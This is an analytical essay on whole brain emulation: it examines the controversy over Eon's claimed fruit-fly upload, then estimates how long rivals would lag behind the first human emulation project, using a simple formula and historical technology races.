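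The program runs in 15-millisecond cycles. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates how activity spreads. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. One type sets the fly's forward speed, two others set its turning, and others start grooming or feeding. Finally, the body moves, which changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

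The brain model sends commands such as "forward" or "turn" to separate controllers, which move the legs and had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compared the command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. A living fly has over a thousand such neurons, and they work in groups. The team also chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. It called the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because that activity had little influence on what the fly did.

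### Why neuroscientists objected

The most serious objection was that the body could have produced much the same video without the brain. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The result would look almost the same. NeuroMechFly's makers had already published a video of similar behaviour without using a connectome.

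The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, noted in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that the arena may have left the fly only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A body that balances and steps by itself can also turn badly timed signals into a normal walk. Much of the flickering in the video came from the separate visual model, which its makers had trained on a task using wiring sampled from many copies of the same circuit.

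Outsiders could not check the rest. Eon had released code for the brain model, most of which was already public, but not for the new part, the link between brain and body. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that Eon had still not explained the 91%. The number matches the share of Shiu's 2024 predictions that agreed with experiment. If that is its source, it measures how well a brain model without a body predicted lab results, not how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

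Some of the criticism went too far. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the model left out neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. The model includes both, but crudely. It uses predicted transmitters to determine whether a connection excites or inhibits, and estimates the connection's strength from the number of synapses. Eon had also warned in its technical account that the results did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce all of a fly's behaviour, but by then millions of people had seen the simpler claim.

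Eon's staff disagreed about what to call the result. Shiu accepted that it was not a full copy and said he would prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg stood by "uploaded" and told The Verge that he thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense. He argued that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replied that by that definition Shiu's original model was already a partial upload, as was any other model that used real wiring.

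The Carboncopies Foundation wants proof that an emulation reaches its results in the same way as the brain it copies, not just that it can complete a task such as solving a maze. Its neurons should fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the living animal's, both during a task and at rest. For a fly, the foundation would check whether the model has the internal compass that tracks the direction of a real fly's head, whether its responses change with the animal's state as they should, and whether it has the memories of the individual fly. The foundation also wants the evidence published in a journal, with open code and data that others can audit. Specialists have not agreed on a complete list of tests, and Eon says it is drafting its own framework.

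This standard is stricter than a commercial investor needs. An emulation that did a lawyer's work reliably would be valuable even if its neurons fired in unfamiliar patterns. But at an early stage, internal evidence is the best guide to whether a method will work on a larger brain. For example, if a prewritten controller makes the fly walk, its walking doesn't show that copying a mouse's wiring will produce a working mouse emulation.

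### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered Eon with an experiment. Her team had started it in December 2025 and hurried to finish it when the video came out, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The sphinx of the title had the brain of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, and the body of a fly.

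In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and her colleagues kept the worm network's connections fixed. The virtual fly's body sent sensory signals into the worm network, and a separate artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They trained this second network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. It scored well when the legs moved like those of a real walking fly, and after training the sphinx walked.

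The team concluded that the trained network had done all the learning and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they did not test this. Reviewers for the journal eLife, which published the study with their comments, asked for comparisons with a randomly connected network and with a version in which the worm's connections were shuffled.

Two of the reviewers questioned whether the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, and walking is rhythmic too, so the training may have found and used a real biological rhythm. One of them suspected that a worm's wiring would be much harder to adapt to other behaviours, such as steering by sight. The experiment shows that a body with the wrong brain can produce a lifelike walk, but not how far the same method extends.

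It is also not a replica of Eon's system. Eon described hand-chosen links between the brain and controllers that already knew how to walk, although The Transmitter reported that the company also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts. Brunton's team did not have the code, so it had to guess how the system it was criticising worked. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, said more generally that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

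One reviewer asked how the team would have known that its model was meaningless if it had used a fly's brain and wired the senses correctly. Investors would face the same difficulty with an honest but mistaken project. Shuffling the connections gives a partial answer, and it would work for a human emulation too. Examiners could scramble the scanned connections, leave the rest of the program unchanged and start another conversation. If the machine still spoke fluently, they would know that its fluency didn't come from the scanned connections.

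### Did money follow?

Many people believed Eon at first. *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the claim but noted that the work was unpublished and that Hanson was an adviser. Carboncopies called Futurism's coverage of the video entirely uncritical. Elon Musk replied "wow", and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who has written a book with Wissner-Gross, called the fly a living being. In December 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still described the fly as the first animal with a working digital brain and repeated the 91% figure.

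There is little sign that this attention turned into investment. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), a summary of a 9 March interview, reports that Eon was then starting to raise money for work on mice and eventually humans. The funding on record is a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs. Untapped Ventures, which took part, announced the round in an undated note that doesn't mention the March video. Eon does not appear to have announced a later round by early December.

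There is also no evidence that the video led anyone to start a new project. Brunton had reviewed several grant applications for similar work before the video appeared. No public information connects the video with the Stanford digital-twin initiative that The Transmitter covered in November. Private deals may still have taken place, and academic grants often take more than nine months to arrange.

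Untapped's note also suggests that some investors are poor judges of such claims. It refers to a finished map of the whole mouse brain, which nobody has made, and credits Shiu with the first upload of a fly's brain, apparently meaning his 2024 model.

Hanson's prediction concerned a human emulation that people could question for themselves, so Eon's disputed fly is not a fair test of it. But the episode bears on *f*, since every announcement that specialists reject gives investors another reason to doubt the next one. Carboncopies fears a repeat of cold fusion, a supposed source of almost limitless energy that two chemists announced at a press conference in 1989. Other laboratories could not reproduce it, and the subject still carries a stigma. Preserving Hope warns of a more immediate danger, that money will go to the groups making the boldest claims instead of those doing the basic work.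 If that happened before the first human prototype, there would be fewer competent followers when the prototype arrived.

### Could the leader keep quiet?

Disbelief may help a leader that wants more time. If outsiders dismiss the news, as many people dismissed early reports of the Wright brothers' flights, rivals lose months even though the leader has hidden nothing. A leader could also try to keep its success secret from the start.

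The developers of the first emulation have two secrets to protect, the fact that it works and the method used to make it. News that it works raises *q* and brings in money, but followers must still find their own way of making one. The method includes how to prepare the tissue, which details of the neurons to model and how to set the numbers that a scan doesn't supply. If only the method leaks, rivals have one more unproven approach among many. If both leak, rivals have a reason to spend money and a good idea of what to spend it on.

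In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected leaks to keep any lead small. He thought humans gained their enormous lead over other animals because human innovations hardly ever reached other species. Farmers and industrialists learned from their neighbours, and their leads were much smaller. Emulation projects would all be run by people, who change jobs, talk to suppliers and copy one another.

Shulman replied that firms quite often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and gave Google and the hedge fund Renaissance as examples. Armed forces have kept secrets for much longer when the people involved believed in the cause, although Soviet sympathisers passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than early humans did to chimpanzees, not that secrets were impossible to keep.

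That is a very low bar, so both men could be right. A project could hide a prototype for six months and still be no more than a year ahead when its nearest rival finished. Secrecy becomes decisive if it lasts until the emulation is cheap enough to sell. Even with Hanson's shortcuts, that could take about seven years, far longer than the few months in Shulman's business examples.

Keeping the project secret would depend heavily on the loyalty of its staff. Shulman thought a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people. If just 1,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one would do so is 63% in the first year, and a leak within seven years is almost certain. If the project could find people ten times less likely to talk, the chance would fall to about 10% in the first year and 50% over seven.

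Hanson doubted that a commercial project would select for loyalty. He expected it to scan people who made sane emulations and could earn high wages, and he saw no reason to expect exceptional devotion from them or their copies, since even twins fight. Shulman thought ordinary commercial motives were unlikely to govern the choice of whom to scan. A chief executive who understood what emulations would do to the world might prefer to scan close friends and relatives, and a government could choose people who shared its aims. Either could test the emulations' loyalty before trusting them with anything. Once copies did most of the research, the project could also grow without hiring more people who might talk.

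The critic of emulation research mentioned earlier doubts that any project could stay secret from start to finish. A human emulation would take many years, and its makers would first have to build models of single cells, patches of cortex and smaller brains. These partial emulations would be useful in themselves, especially to AI companies looking for new ideas. The critic points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data that would reveal the brain's "core algorithm". Tools and know-how would spread as people changed jobs. Just learning that something was possible would prompt others to find their own way of doing it, which the critic calls stimulus diffusion.

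The critic wants to show that emulation research would speed up AI, and much of the case against secrecy is a judgement about practical difficulties. The critic admits that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little brain emulation has yet achieved. The argument is also about years of research, so it has little bearing on whether a project could hide its final success for a few months. But if it is right, followers would already know most of the leader's general approach when the prototype appeared, and would lack only the last set of details that made it work.

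Rivals could have known what Eon was building well before its video appeared. Every major part of its virtual fly came from published research. Early in 2025 the company approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about a collaboration that never happened, and later that year it presented the fly at a large neuroscience conference. A future project with more to lose would presumably be more careful, but it would probably start from the same public research.

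Proving the result would also make it harder to keep secret. Publishing code and data, as Carboncopies asks, would give followers much of the method. A leader that needed investors might offer only a conversation with the emulation about private memories, which would reveal much less. Shulman suggested approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives in secret, perhaps anonymously. But an anonymous project can't let examiners watch the scan or inspect the computers, the checks that would now distinguish an emulation from a language model. A government-backed project might not need to convince anyone else.

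An employee who leaked the news would also struggle to be believed. A rumour of a talking emulation would be easy to dismiss, and a recording would be easy to fake. A copy of the emulation would be far more convincing, and anyone who could afford to run it would have a working prototype without scanning a brain. At four bytes for each of some 300 trillion connections, the file would be about 1.2 petabytes. Sending it over a ten-gigabit line would take eleven days, which would give a watchful project time to notice.

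## How far ahead would the first project be?

Suppose news of a prototype gets out and investors believe it, but the leader keeps most of its method secret. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson doubted that the leader could then be much more than a year ahead. He gave no calculation for this figure. The reasoning takes up only a few sentences of his post, and it rests on four premises:

1. There are only a few distinct ways to make an emulation, so some rivals are probably using much the same approach as the leader.
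2. Rivals are already at work when the leader succeeds, and the closest of them have done most of the job.
3. The news brings them a great deal of money, which speeds up the rest.
4. Knowledge leaks out of the leading project.

If all four premises are true, the nearest rival shouldn't be far behind. But the lag could still be three years rather than one, because money speeds up brain research only a little.

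Hanson noted that the argument could fail if there are many very different approaches, because rivals may then have to "retool" before they can copy the one that worked. He set this possibility aside because he couldn't imagine that many approaches.

### A formula for the lag

On the day the leader succeeds, a follower still has some work to do. Let *W* be the number of years this work would take at the follower's old pace. New money multiplies the pace by *k*, except for *f* years of work that money can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If the follower first has to change its equipment and methods to match the leader's, it also needs a retooling delay, *d*. Then

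lag = *d* + *f* + (*W* − *f*)/*k*.

Take a follower with five years of work left and a retooling delay of six months. Its lag in years depends on how much money speeds it up:

| Years of work that money can't shorten | Old pace | Twice the pace | Five times | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

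These numbers give Hanson's one-year lag only if the pace rises tenfold and money can shorten all of the work. If money can't shorten one year of the work, the lag nearly doubles, to 1.9 years. Spending enough to go from ten times the old pace to a hundred times saves less than six months, and no amount of money can bring the lag below *d* + *f*.

If the money never comes, the follower stays at its old pace and finishes after 5.5 years. If nobody else is at work, a newcomer has to do the whole job. Suppose the job takes 15 years at an ordinary pace, including four that money can't shorten. Even if money makes the other 11 years of work go ten times faster, the lag is 5.1 years. The leader could easily have no active rivals, because Hanson expected most projects to give up within a decade, and the leader might succeed just after a wave of closures. A newcomer could save some time by hiring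 the failed projects' staff and buying their data.

Leaks help a well-funded follower less than one might expect, unless they concern the slow parts of the work. One follower in the table has a year of work that money can't shorten and does the rest at ten times its old pace. A leak that halves its total work but leaves that year untouched cuts the lag only from 1.9 years to 1.65, because money had already sped up the rest. A leak that halves the slow year instead cuts the lag to 1.4 years. So the results of slow experiments, including the failures, would be among the most useful things a departing employee could take to a rival.

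Some researchers would rather publish such results. OpenWorm is an open project to build a computer model of the worm *C. elegans*. In a discussion of the forum post *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, its coordinator argued that if the public doesn't fund this work, private backers probably will, and they may keep the results to themselves. He preferred to spread the technology widely so that no small group could control it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also tentatively favoured open research, but only if the computers that run emulations can be made secure. If they can't, openness may be the more dangerous choice. Publishing would give followers more of the leader's knowledge and leave them less to do.

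### When rivals are using a different approach

Hanson's first premise requires enough rivals relative to the number of approaches, which need not be very small. Suppose ten projects are at work, as in the earlier example of entry before any proof, and each picks an approach at random. The chance that at least one of the leader's nine rivals shares its approach is 87% if there are five approaches and 37% if there are twenty. With five approaches but only two rivals, a realistic number if an attempt costs tens of billions of dollars, the chance is 36%.

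Scientists at different projects read the same papers, so most projects would probably choose the same approach. If that approach works, the leader will have plenty of close rivals. If it fails and the leader succeeds with something unusual, almost everyone else will have to retool at once.

Researchers can already scan a brain in several ways, including electron microscopy and expansion microscopy. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe X-ray microscopy, which is still at an early stage but can image much thicker pieces of tissue and so needs fewer slices. Researchers can also model a neuron at several levels of detail and set the model's parameters in several ways, which allows dozens of combinations overall. But a follower rarely needs to change everything, because the parts are partly separable. It could run the leader's neuron model on its own scan, whatever the scanning method, provided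 the scan recorded what the model needs.

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells clearly but reveal little about their molecules, such as the types of receptor at each synapse or the ion channels in each membrane. Suppose the leader discovers that an emulation stays sane only if its model includes the receptor types. A rival with a complete, carefully proofread map of a human brain might lack that information, and would probably have to start again with another brain and different chemistry. If retooling takes two years, the lost work could raise what is left from five years to eight at the old pace. If money can't shorten two of those eight years, the rival would lag by 4.6 years even if it did the other six years' work ten times as fast.

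But a follower can avoid the retooling delay by continuing with its own approach instead of copying the leader's. If it has five years of work left at its old pace, and new money speeds up all but one of those years tenfold, it finishes in 1.4 years. A variety of approaches therefore lengthens the lag only if the rivals' approaches are dead ends or much slower. A follower may not know whether its own is one of these. The leader's success shows that some method works, but if the leader keeps the method secret, a rival could spend its new money on the wrong one.

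### What money can't hurry

The most obvious shortage is of skilled people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that probably no more than 5,000 people worldwide work on brain emulation or in the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of staff. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that 10,000 people researching for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten years. Insights are rare, and researchers often can't plan one experiment until they have the results of the last.

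To illustrate the effect on *k*, suppose that a project's pace rises with the square root of its staff. A follower with 50 people would then need 5,000 to go ten times faster, which is everyone in the field and neighbouring fields. If it hires only enough people to reach 500, its pace rises about 3.2 times. With five years of work left and six months of retooling, its lag is 2.1 years, or 2.8 years if money can't shorten one of those five years of work.

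The first project's lead depends on how far behind its nearest rival is, not the average one. Investors would probably give the most money to whichever rival looked closest to success, and scientists who wanted to share in that success would prefer to join it. Competition for staff might therefore ruin most of the new projects but leave one very well staffed. A follower could also speed up without hiring so many people if AI makes proofreading almost free and helps to design experiments, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts.

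AI can't do away with the physical work of scanning. The imaging is easy to divide, since a job that takes 20 microscopes five years should take 100 microscopes one year. But manufacturers that sell a few specialised machines a year can't fill an order for thousands straight away. Suppose a follower has five years of work left, and all of it can go ten times faster once new equipment and staff arrive. They take a year to arrive, and until then the work continues at its old pace. If the follower spends six months retooling before that year begins, the lag is 1.9 years, the same as if money couldn't shorten one year of the work. If it orders the equipment on the day of the news and retools while it waits, the lag falls to 1.45 years.

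Testing the finished emulation also takes time. Miller's imagined prototype thinks at a tenth of human speed, so a project would have to run it for ten weeks to find out whether it stays sane and keeps its memories for a week of its own time. If the follower needs five attempts, and has to learn from each before it makes the next, the tests alone would take almost a year. More computers would let it test several versions at once, but might not let it run any one version faster, because extra chips wouldn't remove the delays in moving data between them.

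These delays make a lag of two or three years easier to defend than a lag of one year, if the nearest rival has five years of work left when the leader succeeds. Hanson's figure holds only if the rival has less work left or learns a lot from the leader.

### If computing arrives last

An emulation requires computing, scanning and cell models, and any of the three could be the last to arrive. How much work the nearest rival has left, and how far money can shorten it, depends on which one comes last.

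If computing power is the last requirement to be met, several projects already have good scans and cell models but can't afford to run a human emulation. They can emulate small animals and estimate when a human emulation will become affordable. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would normally succeed 6.6 years after the leader. But if investors respond to the leader's success by giving the rival ten times as much money, it can rent the same computing power, and its lag shrinks to the weeks or months it takes to set up the machines and test the result.

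Hanson's estimate fits this case best, though even a year may be too long. News of the first success would also change the least here, since emulated animals will already have convinced many investors. Many projects would succeed at about the same time because they were all waiting for the same thing.

The first project could keep its lead if an emulation needs so much computing that the world can't supply a second set of machines. In some of the scenarios in Sandberg's 2014 model, a single emulation uses more electricity than the whole world generates. The model leaves out the cost of that electricity, which would probably make those scenarios unaffordable. A milder shortage of chips or power could still protect the leader for a while.

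### If cell models arrive last

Suppose several groups have good scans and cheap computers, but all their models fail because they leave out something important, until one team discovers what it is. Sandberg warns that this could happen suddenly, perhaps after so long without visible progress that most people have stopped watching the field. Hanson's second premise would then be doubtful, because many of the projects that might have been close rivals would already have shut down.

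The general form of this argument comes from a conference paper about AI, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). The paper examined the claim that human-level AI would follow within about two decades of cheap, human-level computing power. Critics usually reply that researchers could have fast computers and still not know how to write the program. According to Sandberg's summary of the paper in *Why early singularities are softer*, the consequences depend on whether computing power or software is the obstacle. If it is computing power, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of computers. If it is software, computers will keep improving while researchers search for the program, and by the time they succeed there will be far more computing power than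 one copy needs.

A hardware overhang is a surplus of existing computing power that could run many emulations as soon as researchers gain the missing knowledge. Sandberg noted that the idea extends to emulations if researchers get stuck on the neuroscience.

Sandberg's 2014 model gives some idea of the possible size. It estimates how many emulations $1 million could run in the year when the first one becomes possible. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the answer is at most one, and it can be as low as a thousandth, which corresponds to a prototype that costs $1 billion. If scanning or cell models come last, that limit doesn't apply. Most scenarios in the densest group have fewer than a thousand emulations per $1 million, but some scenarios in the model have billions. The largest numbers occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and computers have improved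 for decades before the other requirements are met. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those cases.

Even a modest overhang makes the same lag matter more. In Miller's example, a leader with a year's head start has only one slow emulation, which costs $3 million per hour of thought. If $1 million could instead run a thousand emulations, a leader with $1 billion could run a million of them from the start. There would be no long wait for a marketable emulation, because the prototype would already be one.

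An overhang also helps small followers, because they no longer need a rich backer to pay for computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the online reading guide, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance of making machine intelligence. If the missing piece of a cell model became public, hundreds of groups could try using it.

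So the lag in this case could be very long or very short. Suppose a follower would need ten more years to find the missing piece at its old pace, including three years of experiments that money can't shorten. If it takes six months to retool and then does the other seven years of work ten times faster, it finishes in 4.2 years. But if one of the leader's employees reveals the missing piece, and the follower already has a suitable scan, it may need only six months to add the new feature and test the result. Hanson's fourth premise, that knowledge leaks, then matters far more than his third.

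A follower might also learn something without a leak. If outsiders can see roughly how much computing the leader uses, they can rule out models that would need much more. If they know where the leader's scan came from, they know which details it could have recorded. These clues would narrow the search but might still leave years of experiments.

### If scanning arrives last

Scanning falls between the other two. Progress is easier to see than in cell modelling because it consists largely of faster microscopes and bigger pieces of mapped brain. Sandberg treated scanning as an engineering problem and assumed that a serious effort would take about ten years, like the project to read the human genome, give or take another ten. Rivals could see the leader adding microscopes and plan accordingly. Computers would already be fast enough, so there could still be an overhang.

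Money would close a gap in scanning more slowly than a gap in computing, because a project can rent a supercomputer but not a finished scan. Two projects that started the same two-year scan eight months apart would probably finish about eight months apart, even if their budgets changed in the last few months. The leader's success would therefore do little to speed up a rival that was already close, and new entrants would have to wait for microscopes.

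A rival could avoid most of this delay if it obtained a copy of the leader's scan, which would be much easier to steal than the scanning equipment. Sandberg also expected that if scanning is the last of the required technologies to be developed, people might make many emulations from very few brains. If the owner of a scan licensed it, other companies could build on it within months. They would then all have emulations of the same person, and would compete on how cheaply and how well they ran them.

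### Which order is most likely?

Sandberg's 2014 model doesn't settle which technology would be ready last, because the most likely answer depends on which historical computer prices he used. In the main version, computing is last in 56% of scenarios, cell models and the related neuroscience in 35%, and scanning in 8%. With a different set of prices, the figures are 32% for computing, 51% for neuroscience and 17% for scanning. Sandberg also had to guess the pace of neuroscience in both versions.

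The 2014 model also complicates the rule that early arrivals are gentle and late ones abrupt. Shulman and Sandberg's argument suggests that success will come late if knowledge is the obstacle. In the model, however, emulation tends to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning holds it up than when computing does. This is partly because Sandberg assumed that serious scanning research would begin within 30 years, and partly because in some scenarios computers take a very long time to become just powerful enough. An early emulation could therefore still come with a large overhang.

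Writers on the subject broadly agree that cheap computers without good cell models are a bad combination. *OpenWorm and differential technological development* concludes from Hanson's blog post "Bad Emulation Advance" that people should support research on cell models, ideally at the expense of research on faster computers. A commenter on the post reasoned that the sooner cell models are ready, the weaker the computers available to run them will be. Sandberg reached a similar view in *Why early singularities are softer*. He wanted more work on scanning and the neuroscience that emulation needs, but asked who would want to slow down progress in computers. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought that faster hardware was bad on balance.

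Bostrom and Sandberg disagree about the side effects of speeding up neuroscience. Bostrom feared that it would lead to AI loosely based on the brain, which he thought would probably be more dangerous than a faithful copy. Sandberg thought that insights from the brain could be fairly good news if they produced AI early, while computing power was still scarce. Both were considering a world in which AI progress depended on such insights, but AI has since advanced a long way without a brain emulation.

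Sources also disagree about whether emulation would arrive abruptly. Bostrom suggested that emulations might bring a slower transition than AI, perhaps because they would run less efficiently and leave less of an overhang. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* questions this, arguing that there is an unusual reason to expect a sudden jump. A comment under it explains that most technologies improve gradually because people design each version, whereas with emulation they would in effect be stealing a finished design from nature. The comment compares this to an advanced civilisation keeping its machines locked in a nearby vault, where people slowly learning to pick locks would get nothing for years and then all the machines at once.

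The analogy works well if accurate cell models are the last requirement to be met, because a nearly correct model may be useless. It works less well if computing power comes last. The jump from a monkey's mind to a human one would still be large, but the first human emulation would be slow and expensive, and everyone would have expected it. Bostrom's slower transition is plausible in that case, but hard to defend if cell models come last.

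The same writers also disagree about whether a long lag would be bad. Sandberg worried that a sudden breakthrough would give the first project a strong advantage and tempt it to neglect safety. Bostrom thought a slower transition might be easier to control, but he considered it a drawback that several groups would then probably share power. The coordinator of OpenWorm wanted several groups to share power.

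### What is furthest behind today?

Computing looks the closest to ready, unless a faithful emulation needs something close to molecular detail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate a whole insect's nervous system using simple neuron models. Memory and communication between chips are still serious problems, but engineers can measure them and know broadly how to reduce them.

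Judging by the amount of data alone, scanning a whole human brain is much further away, since even a small mammal's brain can produce an exabyte (a million terabytes) of images. But researchers already know how to map a cubic millimetre of brain, so most of the remaining work is to make the process faster and cheaper, and more funding can often solve that kind of problem.

Cell models are probably the furthest behind, because nobody knows how much work is left. Researchers can't yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure. They could learn how the two are related by recording a brain's activity and then mapping the same brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that such paired data are extremely rare. Even where they exist, the map often lacks the molecular details that a model needs. Passive recording may also not be enough, because several models can fit the same activity.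 To tell the models apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what the others do.

The clearest warning is the worm C. elegans, whose 300 neurons have been hard to emulate even though researchers have its wiring map and enough computing power. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a forum post, reviewed two attempts and found that neither had produced a simulation that behaved like the animal. One was OpenWorm, and in 2015 a member of that project told CNN it was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be. The researcher behind the other attempt had left it in 2012.

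These failures may reflect a lack of effort as much as the difficulty of the problem. OpenWorm was at one point raising money from the public, and the 2014 forum poster was wondering whether to add to a $250 pledge. Since 2008, the amount of neural activity that recording methods can capture has grown about a hundredfold, and researchers have now proposed systematically testing how every neuron in a small nervous system responds to its inputs. The simple fly model's success with feeding and grooming also suggests that some circuits can be modeled without much detail. With serious funding, progress on small animals could be much faster than the last decade's record implies.

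For now, cell modeling is the most likely obstacle, and it is also where Hanson's estimate is least reliable. The detailed study of small animals that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend may be the best way to change this. If laboratories did this work openly and it succeeded, every later project would start with much the same cell models. The race to a human emulation would then depend mostly on microscopes and computers, and the first project would find it much harder to surprise its rivals.

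## How long did followers need in earlier technology races?

Hanson reached his one-year figure by argument, and earlier technology races offer a separate check on it. In each case below, someone had a crude or very expensive first success, the news got out, and others tried to match it. The lag from the first success measures how long the leader was alone. Hanson's argument is about how quickly money and attention close the gap, and the lag from the day rivals believed the news measures that.

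### The atomic bomb

The idea of an atomic bomb was never secret. Ord's *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* (2022) points out that scientists in many countries knew in advance how much such a weapon might matter, and tried to make one. The United States tested the first on 16 July 1945, after spending about $2 billion. The Nazis had decided against a similar effort, as *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, explains, though many scientists on the American project believed they were racing Germany. The Soviet Union had a project, but its main laboratory employed fewer than a hundred people in early 1944. So the United States had no close rival when it succeeded, contrary to Hanson's second premise.

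The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the world that an atomic bomb worked. Within a week the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of which methods of making bomb material had worked, including plutonium from reactors and several ways of enriching uranium. A follower could use it to avoid many dead ends, but it left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. American intelligence later estimated that more than 300,000 people worked on it, most of them in uranium mining. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

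The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design supplied by spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb to his Soviet contact in June 1945, before anyone had tested it. Soviet designers also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in September 1951. That date suggests that espionage saved them about two years at most, and historians usually estimate one to two years.

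Stolen plans did much less to speed up the slowest part of the work, making plutonium. The United States tested its first bomb 31 months after starting its first reactor in December 1942. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and took 32 months to reach a test, even though its team had the American design the whole time. Before starting the reactor, the team had spent 16 months finding enough uranium and making graphite that was pure enough. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought that about a hundred tons of uranium oxide his colleagues found in defeated Germany had saved a year.

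Britain had the knowledge without needing spies, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it spent far less. It first tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the United States and almost six years after its government decided to build one.

The United States badly overestimated its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

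### Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903. The longest covered 260 metres in 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for 39 minutes and cover 24 miles, but few people had seen them do it. They then stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for a customer who would sign a contract before watching a demonstration. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted their story.

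Much of the Wrights' method was public by then or soon afterwards. The engineer Octave Chanute had described their gliders to an audience in Paris in 1903, and their American patent of May 1906 explained how they twisted the wings to keep the machine level. French inventors made little use of this because they thought the Wrights might be lying, so the method was just one idea among many. They reached the first stage largely on their own. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906, almost three years after the Wrights had flown slightly further.

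The disbelief ended on 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but the spectators, including the French aeroplane builder Louis Blériot, saw him bank and turn with a control that no French pilot had. Less than a year later, on 25 July 1909, Blériot flew about 37 kilometres across the English Channel, nearly as far as the Wrights' longest flight of 1905. A month after that, at an air show in Reims, Henri Farman flew 180 kilometres in about three hours, well beyond Wilbur's 124 kilometres of the previous December. The *Daily Mail* paid Blériot a £1,000 prize for the crossing, and within a few months customers had ordered more than a hundred of his aeroplanes.

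If the clock starts in 1908, this case fits Hanson's estimate very well. But the news only partly explains why the followers were so quick. Blériot had already spent several years building aeroplanes, Farman had flown a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908, and French workshops made excellent light engines. They mainly lacked good control in the air, and they could learn a lot about that by watching Wilbur and reading the patent. If everyone had believed the Wrights in 1905, the followers would have had much less to build on, and would probably have needed more than a year.

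### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1973 the highest such temperature on record was 23 degrees above absolute zero. In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 30 degrees in a ceramic made from barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. They published in September, under a title that called the result only "possible". Many physicists paid little attention, because earlier claims of this kind had proved wrong.

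A group at the University of Tokyo repeated the experiment in November and identified the compound responsible. Its report to a conference in Boston in early December convinced much of the field. By the end of January 1987, Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama and Paul Chu in Houston had replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and achieved superconductivity at 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. They had surpassed the original result a year after the discovery, less than five months after its publication and about eight weeks after the Boston meeting. In March, around 2,000 physicists attended a session on the new materials in New York.

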